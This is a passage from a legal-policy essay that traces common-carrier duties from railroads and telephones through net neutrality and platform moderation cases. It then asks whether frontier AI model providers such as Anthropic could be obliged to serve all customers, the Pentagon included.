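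A customer could also ask for more safety precautions than the rules required. The federal government did not let cars carrying its radioactive cargo roll free during switching, and it limited the trains to 35 miles an hour, the same limit the railroads wanted for everyone. Disputes with government shippers continued. In *Consolidated Rail Corporation* (D.C. Cir. 1982), eleven railroads challenged an order holding them liable to the Departments of Energy and Defense.

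### Chlorine

Union Pacific tried a different argument in 2009, after a customer asked for rates to ship chlorine, which is toxic to inhale, from Utah to four destinations in Texas and Louisiana. According to the Federal Register (2009), the trips would average 1,900 miles and pass through two places the government classed as high-threat urban areas. Union Pacific argued that the trips were unnecessary, because each destination had ample supplies within 300 miles, and that government agencies had asked it to find ways to reduce such shipments. It did not argue that chlorine was too dangerous to move. It declined to quote rates until the Surface Transportation Board, the Commission's successor, decided whether it had to.

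Union Pacific had a sympathetic case for refusal, since it was trying to keep poison gas out of cities that did not need it. But its argument required a carrier to decide whether a customer needed to make the shipment. The Department of Transportation and the Transportation Security Administration, which might have welcomed fewer shipments, sided with the shippers. Watson's *Shippers Oppose Petition By Union Pacific Seeking STB Permission to Decline Hazmat* reports that only one other railroad, CSX, backed Union Pacific. Bulk Transporter's *NACD hails ruling affirming railroad's hazmat obligation* (2009) reports that the Board ruled that Union Pacific had to provide rates and service to the customer, US Magnesium.

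A railroad that had to carry such cargo could still try to discourage it through price. In a statement published by Railway Age, Union Pacific argued that federal law obliged it to carry the cargo and that its rates should reflect the costs and risks. In a separate case about US Magnesium's chlorine shipments to Arizona, the Surface Transportation Board capped the rates at about three and a half times the variable cost of the trips. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision (*Union Pac. R.R. Co. v. Surface Transp. Bd*, 2010, FindLaw). The cap still let Union Pacific charge well above that cost, but prevented it from using price to discourage the shipments altogether.

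Union Pacific also wanted shippers of such cargo to cover all its liabilities except those caused by its own negligence or fault. The Surface Transportation Board declined to find these terms reasonable because the wording was too broad and the railroad had not adequately justified the terms. As with special trains, the carrier could not refuse the service and had to justify the conditions it attached.

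### Adult messages by telephone

A telephone company had more freedom to refuse customers in the Ninth Circuit's *Carlin Communications, Inc. v. the Mountain States Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1987). The company, Mountain Bell, ran a dial-a-message network alongside its ordinary telephone service. Businesses paid for lines that played recordings, such as weather reports and sports news, to callers. In 1985 Carlin began offering sexual recordings. School officials complained that children were calling, and a deputy county attorney in Arizona threatened to prosecute Mountain Bell. Mountain Bell cut Carlin off six days later and soon adopted a policy of refusing all adult entertainment on the network, even if it was lawful.

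The court treated these as two separate decisions. The first was unconstitutional because an official had used a threat to get Carlin's service shut down before any court had found the recordings obscene. The second was Mountain Bell's own choice, and Arizona's rule that public utilities must serve everyone without discrimination did not forbid it. Judge Sneed considered the policy a reasonable business distinction because it applied to every adult service and Mountain Bell faced possible prosecution for carrying obscene messages. The policy also served the state's aim of protecting children, although it went further than the state's own law. Sneed doubted that traditional utility law suited a network that could play one recording to more than 7,900 callers at once, and said that in running it Mountain Bell resembled "a small radio station" more than a common carrier.

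Judge Canby dissented, arguing that the new policy was not a private choice because the state had never withdrawn its threat. The objection is fair, since Mountain Bell adopted the policy about ten days after the threat. The majority replied that its ruling largely protected the company from further pressure, leaving it free to take Carlin back.

*Carlin* concerned Mountain Bell's recorded-message network and does not give telephone companies a general right to refuse calls they dislike. Sneed wrote that Arizona could still require the company to open that network to all speakers. The case does show that a company may sometimes refuse to carry messages the government cannot ban. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on obscene commercial telephone messages but not on merely indecent ones.

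### Deference and the safety regulator

*Carlin* and the railroad cases differ in too many ways for any single fact to explain their different results. *Carlin* concerned speech on a new kind of service, while the railroads carried freight under a detailed federal statute. Still, Mountain Bell's policy was consistent with the state's, whereas the railroads wanted to override two agencies that had already set standards for the specific danger the railroads feared.

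Wald's presumption depended on those standards. If an agency has dealt with only part of a danger, or has never considered the precaution a carrier proposes, there is much less reason to presume that the precaution is unnecessary. The carrier would still have to show that the precaution was worth its cost. It might also still have to carry the cargo, because Peck based that duty on the statute, the railroads' past practice and public need, as well as on the safety rules.

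The Department of Transportation exempted radioactive shipments by the Departments of Energy and Defense from its safety regulations if they were for national security and designated personnel escorted them. Wald mentioned this exemption in a footnote but did not discuss whether a railroad should have more say over such shipments. The logic of the presumption suggests it should, unless another adequate standard applied, because a court cannot sensibly defer to safety rules that do not cover the cargo.

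## Have courts extended the duty to internet platforms?

Telephone companies owe a duty to serve partly because callers decide what to say and the company only transmits it. Regulators, state governments and at least one Supreme Court justice have tried to apply similar reasoning to the internet. Some wanted to cover companies such as Comcast, which connect people to the internet, and others wanted to cover companies such as Facebook and Google, which select or rank what people find there. Both efforts have mostly failed, but for different reasons.

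### Internet access

Supporters of net neutrality want to bar companies that sell internet access from favouring or excluding users or content. Without such a rule, an access company could slow or block a website for commercial reasons.

The FCC's power to make such a rule depends on two definitions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A company offers a "telecommunications service" if it charges the public to transmit information that users choose, "without change in the form or content". It offers an "information service" if it gives customers a way to store, process, retrieve or otherwise use information. Only companies that offer telecommunications services are common carriers.

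The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) describes how the FCC moved internet access back and forth between the two definitions, usually after a new president took office.

| FCC order | Classification of internet access | Neutrality rules | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable internet only) | Information service | None | Supreme Court upheld the classification in 2005 |
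| 2010 | Information service | Imposed | D.C. Circuit struck down the main rules in 2014 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | Imposed | D.C. Circuit upheld the order in 2016 |
| 2017 | Information service | Repealed | D.C. Circuit upheld the classification in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Restored | Sixth Circuit struck down the order in 2025 |

Courts could uphold opposite classifications because of *Chevron* deference, a doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

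The 2010 order failed because the FCC tried to impose the rules without reclassifying internet access. In *Verizon v. FCC* (2014), the D.C. Circuit accepted the agency's policy reasons for the rules. But it held that the ban on unreasonable discrimination treated internet access companies as common carriers, which the statute did not allow for information services.

The FCC argued that an access company's customers were its subscribers, and that the company could still bargain with each of them. It said websites such as Amazon were not customers because they had not asked Comcast for anything and paid it nothing. The court answered that Comcast served Amazon by carrying its traffic to subscribers, and that the rules obliged Comcast to keep doing so. The court did not think it mattered that the service was free, since the rules were meant to stop Comcast from charging for it later.

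A milder rule might have survived. The D.C. Circuit had earlier let the FCC require mobile companies to offer each other roaming on "commercially reasonable" terms, because that left them substantial room to bargain case by case. A neutrality rule therefore does not always amount to common carriage, but it does if the company must serve everyone on general terms.

In 2015 the FCC reclassified internet access as a telecommunications service and imposed the rules again. According to Justia's *United States Telecom Assoc. v. FCC* (2016), the D.C. Circuit upheld the change and concluded that the First Amendment's protection of free speech was no obstacle. Quimbee's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* explains that the rules covered only companies that presented themselves as indiscriminate conduits. A company that openly sold a filtered internet was exempt.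 The exemption made the rules easier to defend against a free speech claim, but it also let a company escape the duty by announcing that it would be selective, which is the weakness Reid found in holding out.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, which left judges to find the best reading of the statute themselves. The Sixth Circuit did so when it reviewed the 2024 order in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), and held that internet access is an information service. Judge Griffin relied on the word "capability", reasoning that an access company doesn't have to process any information itself because it gives subscribers the capability to retrieve information stored elsewhere, such as films on Netflix's servers.

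The FCC objected that this would make telephone companies information services too, since a caller retrieves information from the person called. Griffin replied that a telephone company transmits what a speaker creates during the call, whereas the statute's definition concerns data already stored on a computer. This distinguishes a conversation from a film, but it doesn't show that Comcast does anything to the film except deliver it. The decision settles how the Sixth Circuit reads the 1996 Act, but it is only weak evidence that access companies aren't carriers in the ordinary sense.

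Both sides in that case agreed that websites, search engines and social media companies offer information services. The FCC listed cloud computing and machine learning among the things such companies do.

The litigation ended in 2025. According to Law360's *In re* case page, the full Sixth Circuit refused in March to rehear the case, and public interest groups decided in August not to go to the Supreme Court. Congress could still amend the Act, and California, Washington and New York have their own net neutrality rules.

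### The Texas and Florida laws

Justice Clarence Thomas raised the idea of treating social media companies as common carriers in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute* (2021), a case that began when President Trump blocked critics on Twitter. Thomas wrote that there was "clear historical precedent" for regulating communications networks much like traditional carriers. No other justice joined his opinion, and the Court disposed of the case as moot without deciding the question. But his opinion encouraged states to try treating social media companies as common carriers.

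Florida and Texas passed laws that year. Florida's law covered platforms with over $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users. Among other things, it banned them from giving lower priority to posts by or about political candidates. Texas banned platforms with more than 50 million monthly users from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint they expressed. The state's lawyer explained that a platform could remove every post about Al-Qaeda, but could not remove only the posts in favour of it.

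Trade associations whose members include Facebook and YouTube challenged both laws, and the appeals courts disagreed. The Eleventh Circuit kept most of Florida's law on hold, reasoning that a platform exercises editorial judgment when it removes or demotes a post. The Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce its law. It held that content moderation is "not speech", and that even if it were, Texas could regulate it to protect a diversity of ideas. The courts also disagreed about whether platforms are common carriers.

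In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings without deciding whether either law was valid. Because the trade associations had asked the courts to strike down the laws as a whole, they had to show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed the constitutional ones. Neither appeals court had made that comparison. The laws might also cover direct messages, Gmail, Uber or the online marketplace Etsy, and nobody had worked out how they would apply there.

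Justice Kagan, writing for a majority of five on this point, still said the Fifth Circuit was wrong about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. She compared them to a newspaper's opinion page and to a parade whose organisers choose the marchers. She reasoned that a company that compiles other people's speech into its own product is speaking, even if it excludes very little. Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of what it considered hate speech from its feed in one quarter of 2021. Kagan concluded that Texas was unlikely to succeed in overriding such choices to correct the balance of views.

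Kagan distinguished these feeds from places where the owner is not expressing anything. A shopping mall had to let visitors hand out leaflets, and law schools had to admit military recruiters whose hiring policies they opposed, because allowing these activities was not speech by the host. The recruiting case shows that an institution can object to the military on principle and still have no free speech right to keep it out.

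*Moody* did not decide whether social media companies are common carriers. Justice Alito, joined by Thomas and Justice Gorsuch, complained that the majority had brushed the argument aside, and called its discussion of the feeds nonbinding. Thomas urged the lower courts to keep considering the doctrine. The majority also left open the status of feeds that only show users what their past behaviour suggests they want. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice if it uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and relies on the tool to determine what is hateful.

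### Ohio's case against Google

Ohio tried to get the same result without passing a law. On 8 June 2021 its attorney general, Dave Yost, asked a state court to declare Google's search engine a common carrier. *AG Yost Appeals Ruling in Google Common Carrier Case* (Ohio Attorney General, 2025) also describes a claim that Google was a public utility. The state argued that Google controlled what people found online and used that control to put its own products ahead of competitors'.

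The complaint cited a study in which about 65% of Google searches ended without a click to another company's site. Google replied that many of those users only wanted a fact, such as a currency conversion or a weather forecast, according to MediaPost's *Ohio Appeals Court Sides With Google In Battle Over Search Results*. This objection is reasonable, since a user who already has the answer doesn't need to click.

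Judge James Schuck let the case proceed at first but dismissed it on 15 August 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Google Search Isn’t a “Common Carrier” (DUH)*, quotes his two main reasons. He found that Google carries nothing for anyone, because it compiles a new results page for each user and, as Ohio conceded, an internet access company then delivers the page. He also found that Google does not serve people "indifferently", because it openly chooses which websites to include and how to rank them.

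Ohio answered the second point by arguing that the test was whether Google responds to any member of the public who types in a query, and Google does. That test is closer to *NARUC*, where the question was whether a business picks its customers, but Schuck looked at how Google treats the information it returns. He was right that Google is selective if the relevant customers are the websites, but if they are the searchers, Google looks very much like a business that serves everyone.

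Ohio appealed, arguing that Schuck had failed to see information as a good that can be transported (Perlman, 2025, *Ohio Asks To Revive Google Common Carrier Case*). The Ohio Court of Appeals ruled for Google on 8 June 2026, five years after the state sued. *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces much of Judge Andrew King's opinion.

King ruled that a common carrier under Ohio law must transport other people's property or passengers and hold itself out as serving everyone indifferently. He found that Google did neither, describing its work as "curation and synthesis, not carriage".

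Ohio had compared Google to a telephone company, so King considered users' queries and Google's results separately. He was willing to assume that Google might have a duty to fairly transmit a query, which the user writes. But Ohio was complaining about the results. King wrote that common carriers "do not create the cargo they transport", and Google had assembled the results page from its own index, using its own ranking and filters.

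King considered the new page Google's own expression, so a duty to rank websites neutrally would force Google to display speech it would rather leave out or push down. Common carrier status would therefore create a First Amendment problem. King also thought federal law might override a state duty, because Congress and the FCC had long treated search engines as information services.

The absence of a fee mattered mainly because it left the court without a suitable remedy. Judges who oversee carriers traditionally ask whether a price is reasonable and whether similar customers pay similar prices. Google charges searchers nothing and earns its money from advertisers, so a court could enforce neutrality only by supervising which results appeared and in what order. *Ohio Appeals Panel Questions Google Common Carrier Case* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the appeals panel had already questioned at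 the April hearing whether such a duty would be manageable.

The apparent conflict with *Verizon*, where free service to Amazon was no defence, arises because the two courts were deciding different questions. The D.C. Circuit was deciding whether a regulator had already imposed a carrier's duties, while King was deciding whether a court should create them without a statute. The lack of a fee is also the weaker of King's reasons, because a search engine that charged a subscription would give a court a price to review but would still be assembling its own results.

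Party loyalty does not explain the outcome, because King had once worked for Yost and was seeking the Republican nomination for the state supreme court, as Goldman notes in *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)*. Goldman, a hostile critic of Ohio's lawsuit, also points out that King repeatedly left the matter to the legislature, even though his free speech reasoning would make it hard for the legislature to do what Ohio wanted.

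### The bottleneck argument

The strongest argument for extending the duty is that a few companies control how people reach an audience. A candidate whom Facebook removes can open an account on another platform, but most voters may not use it. Alito warned that deleting a candidate's account could seriously impair the campaign and voters' ability to make an informed choice. The owner of a website that Google ranks on the tenth page of its results has a similar problem. On this view, a dominant platform is like the Chicago grain elevators in *Munn*, and the public needs protection from its owner's preferences for the same reason.

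King accepted that Google has enormous influence over what people find, but said that *Munn* upheld a law passed by the Illinois legislature and did not authorise judges to impose common carrier status on a new industry because it had become powerful. He also reasoned that Google's market share could not make up for the fact that it does not carry anything.

The Supreme Court gave a different answer in *Moody* on whether legislatures may impose the duty. Kagan pointed out that the Court had already heard the bottleneck argument in a case about newspapers. In 1974 it spent six pages describing how a few owners had come to dominate the press, but still struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they criticised. A government may not force private speakers to carry views they reject simply to improve the balance of debate.

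The bottleneck argument succeeded once, for cable television. Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1997. Alito thought Texas and Florida had a similar interest in a free and open marketplace of ideas. Kagan distinguished the cable rule because Congress wanted to preserve local broadcasting for households without cable, whatever views the stations aired. Her distinction is convincing for Texas, whose governor said when signing the law that platforms were trying to silence conservatives. It is less of an obstacle to a law that protects competitors from a dominant company regardless of their views. Ohio's complaint that Google favours its own products is closer to that kind of law.

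### Carriage and curation

The cases support a working distinction between companies that carry a customer's material unaltered and companies that produce or arrange material themselves. The argument for a duty to serve is much stronger for a company that only carries material. A company that produces or arranges it can respond that it isn't carrying anything for a customer, and often that the government is trying to control its speech.

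The distinction applies to each service separately, so it can divide one company's services. Kagan suggested that Facebook might be speaking when it curates a feed but not when it transmits a direct message. Alito made a similar point about a newspaper that edits its articles closely but prints almost every classified advertisement it receives. Email is harder to classify. King thought Gmail worked more like a common carrier than Google's search engine did, but noted that the Ninth Circuit had doubted whether the doctrine fitted Gmail either.

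Carrying content unaltered is also not enough to create the duty. Internet access companies do little more than carry data, yet they avoided federal common carrier status because of how Congress worded a definition.

Software that chooses content without human judgment complicates the free speech half of the distinction, as Barrett's question about AI moderation shows. It has less effect on the carriage half, because even a results page assembled entirely by software would not return the user's own property unaltered. Goldman thinks the AI summaries Google now places above its search results may lead to a second round of common carrier lawsuits.

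## Would a frontier model provider count as a common carrier?

A frontier model provider is probably not a common carrier under current US law. It sells to the public at posted prices, as railroads did, but its model writes answers instead of delivering something the customer sent. Congress could still impose some or all of a carrier's duties by statute, and researchers have drafted a law that would impose some of them. They mainly want to protect software companies that compete with the providers, and their draft would do little for a government that wants a provider to drop its limits on use.

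### Selling to all comers

Software companies usually buy access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs query the model. Providers publish their API prices and service tiers (Besanson and Celani, *The Inference Bottleneck*, 2026), and a business that accepts the terms can generally sign up without negotiating. This looks a lot like holding out. A usage policy doesn't change that by itself, because *NARUC* allowed a common carrier to offer a specialised service, and a provider that applies the same policy to every customer isn't choosing between them.

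Providers do sometimes refuse customers, though. Anthropic cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party and, in 2025, a coding company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. A court could treat these as exceptions to a general practice of serving everyone, or as evidence that Anthropic had always kept the right to pick its customers. The first reading seems better for ordinary API sales, but a provider could weaken it by refusing more customers, as Reid warned about holding out.

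Contracts with governments look much less like holding out. Anthropic trained a separate model for national security customers, wrote a separate usage policy for the Pentagon, and spent months negotiating over two of its terms. Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic* reports that xAI accepted the all-lawful-use clause that Anthropic was resisting, so the industry had no standard terms on this point. Under the *Express Cases*, a customer cannot insist on a special arrangement, so the Pentagon could at most demand the commercial version of Claude on commercial terms, which include a longer list of restrictions than the one it was trying to remove.

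### What a model delivers

A common carrier moves what its customers give it. Lawrence compared telecommunications with generative AI in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, written while policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division. Both industries need a large investment before they can serve anyone, and can then serve each user cheaply. But Lawrence called telecommunications networks "merely passive pipes", whereas a model produces content itself. Judge King made the same distinction when he ruled that Google's results page was not cargo. The user writes the query or prompt but wants the answer, which the company's system creates.

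The blogger vrypan disputed this in July 2026, arguing that a provider sells computation and should have no more control over its use than a telephone company has over calls. The comparison fits some uses of a model fairly well. A customer who submits a contract for translation gets back the same contract in another language, and the provider has no views about what it should say. But translation changes the form of what the customer sent, so it would not count as a telecommunications service under the 1996 Act. Most other uses, such as asking for a battle plan or a medical opinion, resemble carriage even less.

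Claude Gov fits the category even less well because Anthropic hands over a finished model and plays no part in running it, which is more like selling a machine than operating a service. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, notes that public utilities tend to supply services, and that this gives them power over their customers, who cannot trade the services among themselves. Anthropic has less of that power over a customer that already has a working copy, although the Pentagon would still depend on Anthropic for the next version.

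### Three providers and their followers

Three providers receive nearly 90% of revenue from API access, according to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, according to the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Shares of spending probably understate the competition, because they leave out customers who run open-weight models on their own machines. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' learned parameters, so others can run them, often without paying the developer.

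Economists disagree about whether this concentration will last. Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023) that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, meaning one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several can. Training a model is expensive but answering each additional request costs very little, so a provider's average cost falls as it gains customers. They thought the leading providers might need regulation like that of public utilities, including equal access rights for users. But they expected intense competition among models slightly less capable than the best.

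*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) argues that competition from developers behind the frontier also limits the leaders' power. Each further gain in capability multiplies the computing power needed, so a developer that stops slightly short of the best model saves most of the cost. Better methods also halve the cost of reaching a given level about every eight months. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a much better one, V3, for just over $5 million, not counting the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib argue that if the cost of laying track had fallen that quickly, a second railroad could soon have competed with the first.

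Prices also fell as quality improved. OpenAI's o3 model cost $10 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text). GPT-5, its more capable successor released in August 2025, cost $1.25. This drop is hard to reconcile with monopoly pricing.

Defenders of regulation can reasonably reply that the market may be what *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) calls a "serial monopoly", in which the leader keeps changing but each one can exploit its customers while it is ahead. OpenAI had half the API market at the end of 2023, and Anthropic had overtaken it by 2025. A startup that needs the leading model can go bankrupt in the months before a competitor catches up.

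Open-weight models therefore protect customers who can make do with last year's capabilities. They do less for a customer that needs the best model available or a model already cleared for top secret work. The Pentagon was such a customer when it threatened Anthropic, but it still had an alternative. Chatham House points out that OpenAI quickly signed a contract with it. Market power alone also does not create a duty, as Judge King held about Google.

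### Public privilege and public need

Model providers have no franchise like those of the railroads and water companies. vrypan suggests a different basis for the obligation, arguing that the models exist only because of centuries of public knowledge, so "neutrality should become part of the bargain". As a moral argument this resembles Justice Field's, since in both a company owes something in return for what it has received. But the state gave a railroad a power that its competitors lacked, whereas public knowledge is available to every developer.

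The argument from necessity is growing stronger as more people and businesses rely on the models. *Access to Generative AI* (Reslan, Malfacini and Chen, 2026) argues that access to a technology often begins as a privilege and becomes a right once people cannot participate meaningfully in society without it. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) reports that nine out of ten companies in the startup incubator Y Combinator's summer 2025 group were built around AI, and nearly all of them relied on the three leading providers.

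These are good reasons to protect citizens and small firms, but they apply less obviously to governments, which have budgets and legal powers that no startup has. A defence ministry may need a model urgently, but its need differs in kind from that of a traveller turned away from an inn at midnight.

### The answer under present law

Ordinary API sales satisfy the holding-out test fairly well, and the leading providers have some market power. But the model does not carry the customer's material, which alone would probably defeat a common law claim. Judge King's reasoning about Google applies almost unchanged to a chatbot, except that many users pay the provider directly. Those payments would give a court a price to review, but they would not mean that the provider carries the users' material.

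Antitrust law offers little help to customers who want access. Besanson and Celani cite *Verizon v. Trinko*, a 2004 Supreme Court decision that limits when US courts can order a company to deal with others. Regulators would probably also have difficulty imposing a duty to serve without clear authorization from Congress. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that no US agency has authority to license models and that Congress would have to grant it, and a duty to serve would be a similarly large step.

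A provider that is not a common carrier can still be a good candidate for regulation. Sitaraman explains that lawmakers identified public utilities by family resemblance, not with a checklist. Utilities usually supply something that many other activities depend on, in a market where competition works badly. Frontier models fit the first part of this description well and arguably fit the second. This resemblance is a reason for a legislature to act, but it does not impose any duty on providers until one does.

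### What a legislature could impose

After *Nebbia*, US legislatures have wide power to regulate prices and terms of service. They would not have to copy railroad law in full. A policy brief from Vanderbilt University (2023) recommended three tools for AI:

- structural separation, which keeps a company out of businesses that depend on its own service;
- nondiscrimination rules;
- interoperability, which makes it easier to combine or switch between suppliers.

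The brief drew on a longer paper, Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which later neutrality proposals also cite.

Other proposals go further. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) compares the underlying models to electrical infrastructure and favours regulating them as utilities. In November 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed licensing AI companies through federal charters like those of banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that the plan would also separate AI from the large technology platforms and put union and public-interest representatives on company boards. A charter would give providers the kind of public privilege they now lack, so Congress could plausibly make a duty to serve one of its conditions.

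Goldstein and Salib would oppose most of this. They argue that companies fund innovation in the hope of temporary profits, and that controls on price and quality would be especially damaging. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control. Both objections are stronger against full utility regulation than against a rule that only stops a provider from treating similar customers differently.

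### Windsurf and the neutrality proposals

*AI Neutrality*, which Ramzanali and Rajan published in January 2026, proposes a rule of that narrower kind. Their main example is Windsurf, which makes a tool that writes and reviews code. By April 2025, Windsurf had annual revenue of about $100 million, and its tool used a version of Claude by default. OpenAI began talks to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, and in early May the press reported a deal.

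Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending the company's access to some Claude models. A spokesperson said Anthropic was reserving capacity for "sustainable partnerships", but Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold a coding tool, Claude Code, which competed with Windsurf's. Frustrated customers left Windsurf for its competitors. OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf.

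Common carrier law might not have protected Windsurf, because Kaplan's explanation is close to Justice Story's view in *Jencks* that a carrier could refuse someone who meant to harm its business. Ramzanali and Rajan would change that rule by statute.

Their sample law would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among "similarly situated customers", language they adapted from the Communications Act. The ban covers price, speed, reliability and access to new versions of a model. The law would also stop a provider from favouring businesses it owns or has invested in, charging customers for switching to another model, or using their confidential business information to compete with them. Providers could still sell tiers of service at different prices, refuse foreign adversaries and customers on federal sanctions or security lists, and act against fraud, illegal activity and security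 threats.

The draft has no exception for uses that are lawful but that a provider considers harmful. A government agency might therefore argue that the general ban protects it too, since the text covers "customers" and not only competitors. Ramzanali and Rajan mention governments among the organisations that depend on the leading models. But an agency would have to show that the provider treated it worse than a similar customer. A provider that prohibits mass surveillance for all customers has not discriminated against an agency that wants to conduct it. The draft also requires providers to publish their "policies related to denial of service", which implies that they may have such policies.

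Ramzanali and Wheeler made the case to a wider audience at the Brookings Institution in May 2026. They want to stop providers from cutting off or slowing down customers that compete with them, and from using those customers' data to copy the customers' products. They suggest that Congress or the states could pass such rules. The EU's Digital Markets Act already forbids similar conduct by dominant platforms, but the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

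Besanson and Celani's "Neutral Inference" plan is narrower, because it would apply only to a provider that evidence shows to be a gatekeeper. They look for three conditions:

- customers depend on the service and would find it costly to replace;
- the provider sells products that compete with theirs;
- the provider can make the service worse for them without raising its price.

Under Besanson and Celani's proposal, a gatekeeper would have to give outside customers the same quality of service as its own products, after allowing for genuine differences in cost and risk. It would also have to keep records showing how its model chooses between its own tools and other companies', and offer similar buyers fair and non-discriminatory terms. Auditors could test the first duty by measuring response times. Besanson and Celani suggest, as an example of a warning sign, a gap of more than 15% over a seven-day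 window that the provider cannot justify. Measurable tests like this make their proposal easier to enforce than a general ban on unreasonable discrimination. But a defence ministry doesn't sell software in competition with Anthropic, so the proposal has very little to do with the ministry's complaint.

Of these proposals, vrypan's comes closest to the Pentagon's position. It would let providers charge whatever the market will bear, but let customers use the output they paid for in any lawful way. It mainly targets providers' restrictions on distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's output, but its wording matches what the Pentagon wanted. Salcedo (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*, quotes the Pentagon's spokesman asking for use "for all lawful purposes".

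vrypan's rule would have an uneven effect on providers' limits. It protects the use of an answer the customer has already received, so a model could still decline to give one. Training and safeguards would survive, but restrictions on what customers do with the output would not. Anthropic's two limits for the Pentagon were purely contractual, so this rule would have removed much of what the company was trying to keep.

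### Free-speech objections

Any of these laws could face a First Amendment challenge. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that the Constitution protects what models produce because people have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because developers make editorial choices when they select training data, decide how a model should behave, and limit its answers. Barthold compares these choices to those the Supreme Court treated as speech in *Moody*, and rejects the idea that calling AI companies utilities or common carriers would weaken their rights.

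Courts have not resolved this question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. Judge Anne Conway refused a request to dismiss the case on free speech grounds, drawing on Justice Barrett's question in *Moody* about whether a human being makes an expressive choice when software decides. The case later settled. Barthold responds that developers make many such choices before a model produces a word. That convincingly describes how companies build these models, but it is less clear that every answer to every prompt expresses something the company wants to say.

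The objection is also stronger against some proposals than others. A law that made Anthropic sell Windsurf the same Claude it sells everyone else would not change the model's answers, and would resemble the rule that made law schools admit military recruiters. *Moody* would be a serious obstacle to a law that made Anthropic train Claude to answer requests it now declines, because that law would change the model's answers.

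Cancelling a contract term that forbids autonomous weapons falls between the two. It would not change Claude's output, so a court might see it as ordinary business regulation. Anthropic could reply that the law forced it to take part in something it opposes, but the law schools made a similar argument and lost.

### Four customers

Suppose a provider sells a general-purpose model at posted prices, under a policy that forbids using it to monitor individuals or run autonomous weapons. The provider turns away four prospective customers. A hospital wants the model to summarise patient records. A rival developer wants to build a coding tool that competes with the provider's own. A police force wants to track protest organisers' public posts, which is legal in this example. A defence ministry wants to use the model for every lawful purpose, including weapons that choose their own targets.

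| Customer | Common law as it probably stands | Ban on discriminating against competitors | Full duty to serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Provider may refuse | Provider may usually refuse | Provider must serve |
| Rival developer | Provider may refuse | Provider must serve on equal terms | Provider must serve |
| Police force | Provider may refuse | Provider may refuse | Provider must serve unless it can justify the refusal |
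| Defence ministry | Provider may refuse | Provider may refuse | Provider must sell its ordinary service, but can try to justify limits on dangerous uses |

The hospital probably has the most sympathetic case, but a ban on discriminating against competitors does little for it. It would have a claim under the ban only if, for example, the provider had invested in a competing hospital and served that one instead. It might still benefit indirectly if the ban led to more and cheaper medical software.

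The broader wording in *AI Neutrality* could give the police force an argument that a ban limited to competitors would not. If the provider gave the defence ministry looser terms, the police could claim to be a similar customer treated worse. A law enforcement agency might make such a claim about Anthropic's shorter list of restrictions for the Pentagon. The provider would answer that foreign intelligence and domestic policing are different activities under different laws, which seems right. But a provider that grants more exceptions will have to defend such differences more often.

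A full duty to serve would give the defence ministry less than it might expect. The *Express Cases* suggest that the ministry could demand only what the provider already offers the public, so the provider would not have to train a special model for classified work. The ministry could respond that the nuclear fuel cases required railroads to carry material on ordinary terms after they had carried it for years under private contracts, and that a provider with a long record of government work is in the same position. Even if that argument succeeded, the model might decline some requests because of its training, as Claude did at the CDC. To prevent this, a statute would have to regulate the training itself, and the free-speech objection is strongest against that kind of regulation.

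### Safety rules without a safety regulator

A provider under a full duty to serve would probably try to justify some refusals as safety measures. In the nuclear fuel cases, Judge Wald's presumption against such measures rested on comprehensive rules from expert agencies. AI has no comparable rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe US policy as "workarounds, shortcuts, patches, and quick fixes" based on laws written for other industries, and call for a new expert agency. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the president's agreement with AI companies lets them define the scope of their own oversight.

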